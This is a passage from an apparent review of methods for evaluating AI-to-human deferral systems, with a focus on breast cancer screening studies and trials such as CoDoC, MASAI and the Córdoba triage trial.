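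When a rule defers a case in one of these tests, a program looks up an answer that someone gave earlier. That person didn't know the case was hard for a machine, hadn't just worked through fifty other deferred cases, and may not have answered the previous one. Replaying these answers can't show any of the changes in accuracy described in section 8. It does show whether a rule can find the differences between human and machine errors in the records, which is a reasonable first requirement.

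Many tests, including several in section 3, simulate the expert instead of using human answers. Simulation takes few resources and lets researchers plant a weakness and check whether the method finds it. However, the size of the gain then depends mostly on the planted weakness. In section 3's comparison, the choice of method mattered much more with simulated experts than with real human answers.

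Medical studies use simulated people too. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* used simulated clinicians to test models that hide an AI system's output when it is likely to be wrong. The researchers based the clinicians on earlier research and advice from an emergency physician. They list the simulation as a limitation and propose a clinical trial as the next step.

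Outcome records can make a good decision look like a mistake. Suppose a patient is rated urgent, receives fast treatment and recovers. The recovery makes the urgent rating look wrong, although the rating may be the reason the patient recovered. A failure predictor trained on such records could learn to flag helpful decisions as mistakes.

### The missing answer

A system in use produces less complete data than a benchmark. The person answers the deferred cases and the machine answers the rest, so nobody sees how the other would have answered that case. Economists and medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a treatment, because no patient both takes a drug and goes without it. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) applies the methods of those fields to deferral, with the hand-off to a person as the treatment and a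 correct answer as the outcome.

The effect of deferring is easier to measure when the machine can still answer the deferred cases in the background. A hidden record like the one in section 8 provides those answers. The effect is then the person's accuracy on the deferred cases minus the machine's, which is 20 percentage points in the thousand cases.

Sometimes the machine's answers on deferred cases aren't available, for instance because a company won't release them to an auditor. When this happens, Palomba and colleagues compare cases on either side of the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a system defers every case with a deferral score of at least 0.70. Just below the cutoff, the machine answers and is right 72% of the time, and just above it, the person answers and is right 80% of the time. If cases with scores of 0.69 and 0.71 are otherwise alike, the 8-point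 difference comes from who answered. The difference also suggests that the system should defer slightly more, since the person would probably do better on the cases just below the cutoff too.

This method rests on two main assumptions:

- **No interference.** Whether the system defers one case must not affect the answer to another. Fatigue and lopsided sets of cases both violate this.
- **Continuity.** The average accuracy that each party would have must not jump at the cutoff. Researchers can find evidence against this assumption but can't prove it. It would fail if, for example, cases just above 0.70 came from a different scanner than those just below.

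Both versions also require the correct answers, and the second gives no information about cases far from the cutoff. Even with the machine's background answers, an organization doesn't learn how the person would have done on the cases the machine kept. A confident blind spot, like the driving agent's failure near ambulances, would stay hidden in those cases. Sending the person a small random sample of them would help find it.

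Palomba and colleagues tried the framework on artificial data and the four datasets above, using seven deferral methods. They analyzed the most accurate method for each dataset. Deferring 10% of cases raised accuracy on those cases by about 27 points for photographs and 30 points for tweets. Because so few cases were deferred, the whole team's accuracy rose by only about 3 points.

For galaxies, the team's accuracy also rose when the machine kept 80% or 90% of the images, but the effects on the deferred images, 7 and 10 points, weren't statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral wouldn't improve on full automation there. This goes too far, because their correction for hundreds of tests set a very strict threshold, and a gain that misses it may still be real. The team's gain is the effect multiplied by the share of images deferred, so the two can't have opposite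 signs. The framework's contribution here is a margin of error for the gain.

The framework can also estimate the effect of deferral for particular groups. On chest X-rays, deferral raised accuracy by as much as 26 points on the deferred images of men, while the effect for women was smaller and not significant. These results are a reason to compare the two groups directly, which would be needed to establish a difference. The tests used stored human answers, so they show how to analyze a hand-off but not what happens when people take part in one.

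### CoDoC and past medical records

The best-known deferral system in medicine is CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), presented in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022). It is designed to work with a diagnostic AI system that can't be retrained, and it receives only that system's confidence score. From past cases with a score, a clinician's opinion and a confirmed diagnosis, CoDoC estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right at each score. It then defers to clinicians on cases with scores where clinicians do better. Cancers are rare in screening data, so CoDoC smooths its estimates to avoid relying on a handful of cases.

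The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. British screening uses double reading, in which two people read each scan and a further review can settle disagreements. The table compares CoDoC, which can defer to this process, with the AI alone and the readers alone.

| | Cancers caught (sensitivity) | Healthy women cleared (specificity) |
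|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to catch more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

CoDoC also cut the number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The setting that reduces false alarms looks better than double reading on every measure. The other setting is harder to judge, because for every two thousand women it would find about one more cancer and raise about twenty more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues counted its specificity as no worse because their statistical test allowed a drop of up to 5 percentage points, which is a generous margin when more than 98% of the women are healthy.

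Results also depend on how researchers establish the correct answer. In one American dataset, a case counted as cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. Radiologists' sensitivity on these data was 96.7%, compared with 67.6% for double reading in Britain. Much of that difference probably comes from the definition, because a woman whose cancer the radiologist missed would be unlikely to have a biopsy so soon. Longer follow-up finds more of these missed cancers.

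For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved on three of five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays. To test whether a better rule could have helped with the other two, the researchers trained the rule on the test cases and let it defer in as many as ten ranges of scores. Even with this advantage, the rule barely improved on the AI alone, so no hand-off based only on the confidence score could have achieved much for those two systems. A predictor that also examined the X-ray might have helped more, but this check is still easy to run before building a hand-off.

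All these results come from past records. When CoDoC deferred a scan, the researchers used the opinion clinicians had given years earlier in ordinary practice. Dvijotham and colleagues call these simulated workflows and say that prospective studies, which follow new cases as they arrive, are needed to confirm the benefit.

### Replacing stored answers with real readers

Two studies from March 2026 show how much can change when people make the final decisions. Both tested a Google AI system in place of the second of the two readers in British breast screening. Further readers arbitrate when the first reader and the AI disagree. Some centers arbitrate every case in which either recommends recalling the woman for more tests.

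In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation that combined the AI's answers with the first readers' stored answers. At centers that arbitrate every recall, the AI or the first reader flagged 10.2 cancers per thousand women, 17.7% more than the 8.7 flagged by at least one of two human readers. The simulation stopped before arbitration.

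In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) asked 22 readers to arbitrate 8,732 cases from two centers, some from the all-human workflow and some from the workflow with AI.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
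| Healthy women cleared before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Healthy women cleared after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the workflow with AI flagged 17% more cancers, much as in the simulation. After arbitration, the difference was too small to be statistically significant. The percentages are low because the researchers also counted cancers that were found only in the following three years.

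The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. The researchers knew the tumor's location for 84 of them. In 24 of these cases, the AI had marked only the cancer, so the arbitrators rejected correct evidence. In 36, the AI had marked the wrong place, so rejecting its advice was understandable. The arbitrators also removed most of the AI's false alarms. Overall, the workflow with AI performed as well as the human one and needed half as many initial readings, but 53% more arbitrations. That could still be worthwhile, but the benefit is much smaller than the extra cancers in the stored data had suggested.

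Kelly and colleagues also ran their system on 9,266 new cases without letting its answers affect anyone's care. It would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two screening services, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the cutoff using scans from years earlier and had to change it after about two weeks. A hand-off rule with a fixed cutoff could likewise suddenly send people far more cases than they have time for.

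*TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, recommends detecting such shifts with silent tests, in which clinicians don't see the AI's output. According to the framework, measuring how the output changes clinicians' decisions requires showing it to them. A silent test of a hand-off can therefore check the predictor and the number of deferred cases, but not the team's performance.

### Trials with real patients

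The largest randomized trial in this area is Sweden's MASAI trial of mammography screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Of about 106,000 women, half had standard double reading, and an AI system scored the other half's scans from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

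| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, are a valuable measure here because they can show what a screening missed, whoever read the scan. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* cites estimates that 20% to 30% of them could have been spotted at the previous screening.

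The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading wasn't more than 20% worse, but it didn't show that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity was higher with AI, and that difference was statistically significant. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, reports that AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work in the trial by 44.2%.

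These are strong results for the combined system. Radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it, which is augmentation. But no group in the trial had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial can't show complementarity, which would require radiologists with AI to also do better than the AI by itself. It also can't separate the benefit of sending high-scoring scans to a second reader from the benefit of helping radiologists find suspicious areas. Because a radiologist read every scan, the trial didn't test letting the AI decide some cases alone.

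A different Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did include AI alone. According to the same meta-analysis, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, while AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many. This suggests the radiologist added about 6% to what the AI found. But ScreenTrustCAD had AI read every scan alongside the radiologist instead of routing scans by risk, so its result doesn't necessarily apply to MASAI.

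A newer trial in Córdoba, Spain, did let the AI clear some scans without human review. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, studied 31,301 women and applied two strategies to each woman's scan. One was standard double reading. In the other, the AI cleared low-risk scans, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

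The AI strategy reduced radiologists' work by 63.6% and raised the detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per thousand women. Recalls also rose by 14.8%, so the strategy failed the trial's test for not increasing them. The extra cancers and recalls came from scans that radiologists read with AI support, because the AI could only clear a scan or pass it on. The hand-off itself explains the saved work and any cancers missed in the scans that the AI cleared.

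Applying both strategies to every woman partly solves the missing-answer problem, because radiologists also read the scans that the AI cleared. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI cleared 19,917 scans and that standard reading found cancer in 11 of them, or about one in 1,800. Standard reading found another 13 cancers that the AI strategy missed even though radiologists had read those scans with AI support. The AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed.

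However, this design can't measure interval cancers for the AI strategy, because if standard reading found a cancer that the AI had cleared, the woman received care for it and it could never appear later as an interval cancer. The 11 known misses are also a minimum, because they don't include cancers that both strategies overlooked. A randomized trial like MASAI can measure interval cancers through follow-up, but it can't show what the result would have been for the same woman under the other strategy.

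The British GEMINI study tested a hand-off in the opposite direction, using AI to look for cancers that human readers had missed. As described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, radiology staff first read every scan without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI would have recalled her, two or three senior readers reviewed the scan with the AI's suspicious regions marked. Researchers therefore have the staff's and the AI's separate decisions for every woman, and the final decision where the two conflicted. They can use these to measure what the extra review adds, but this part of the study gives readers more work.
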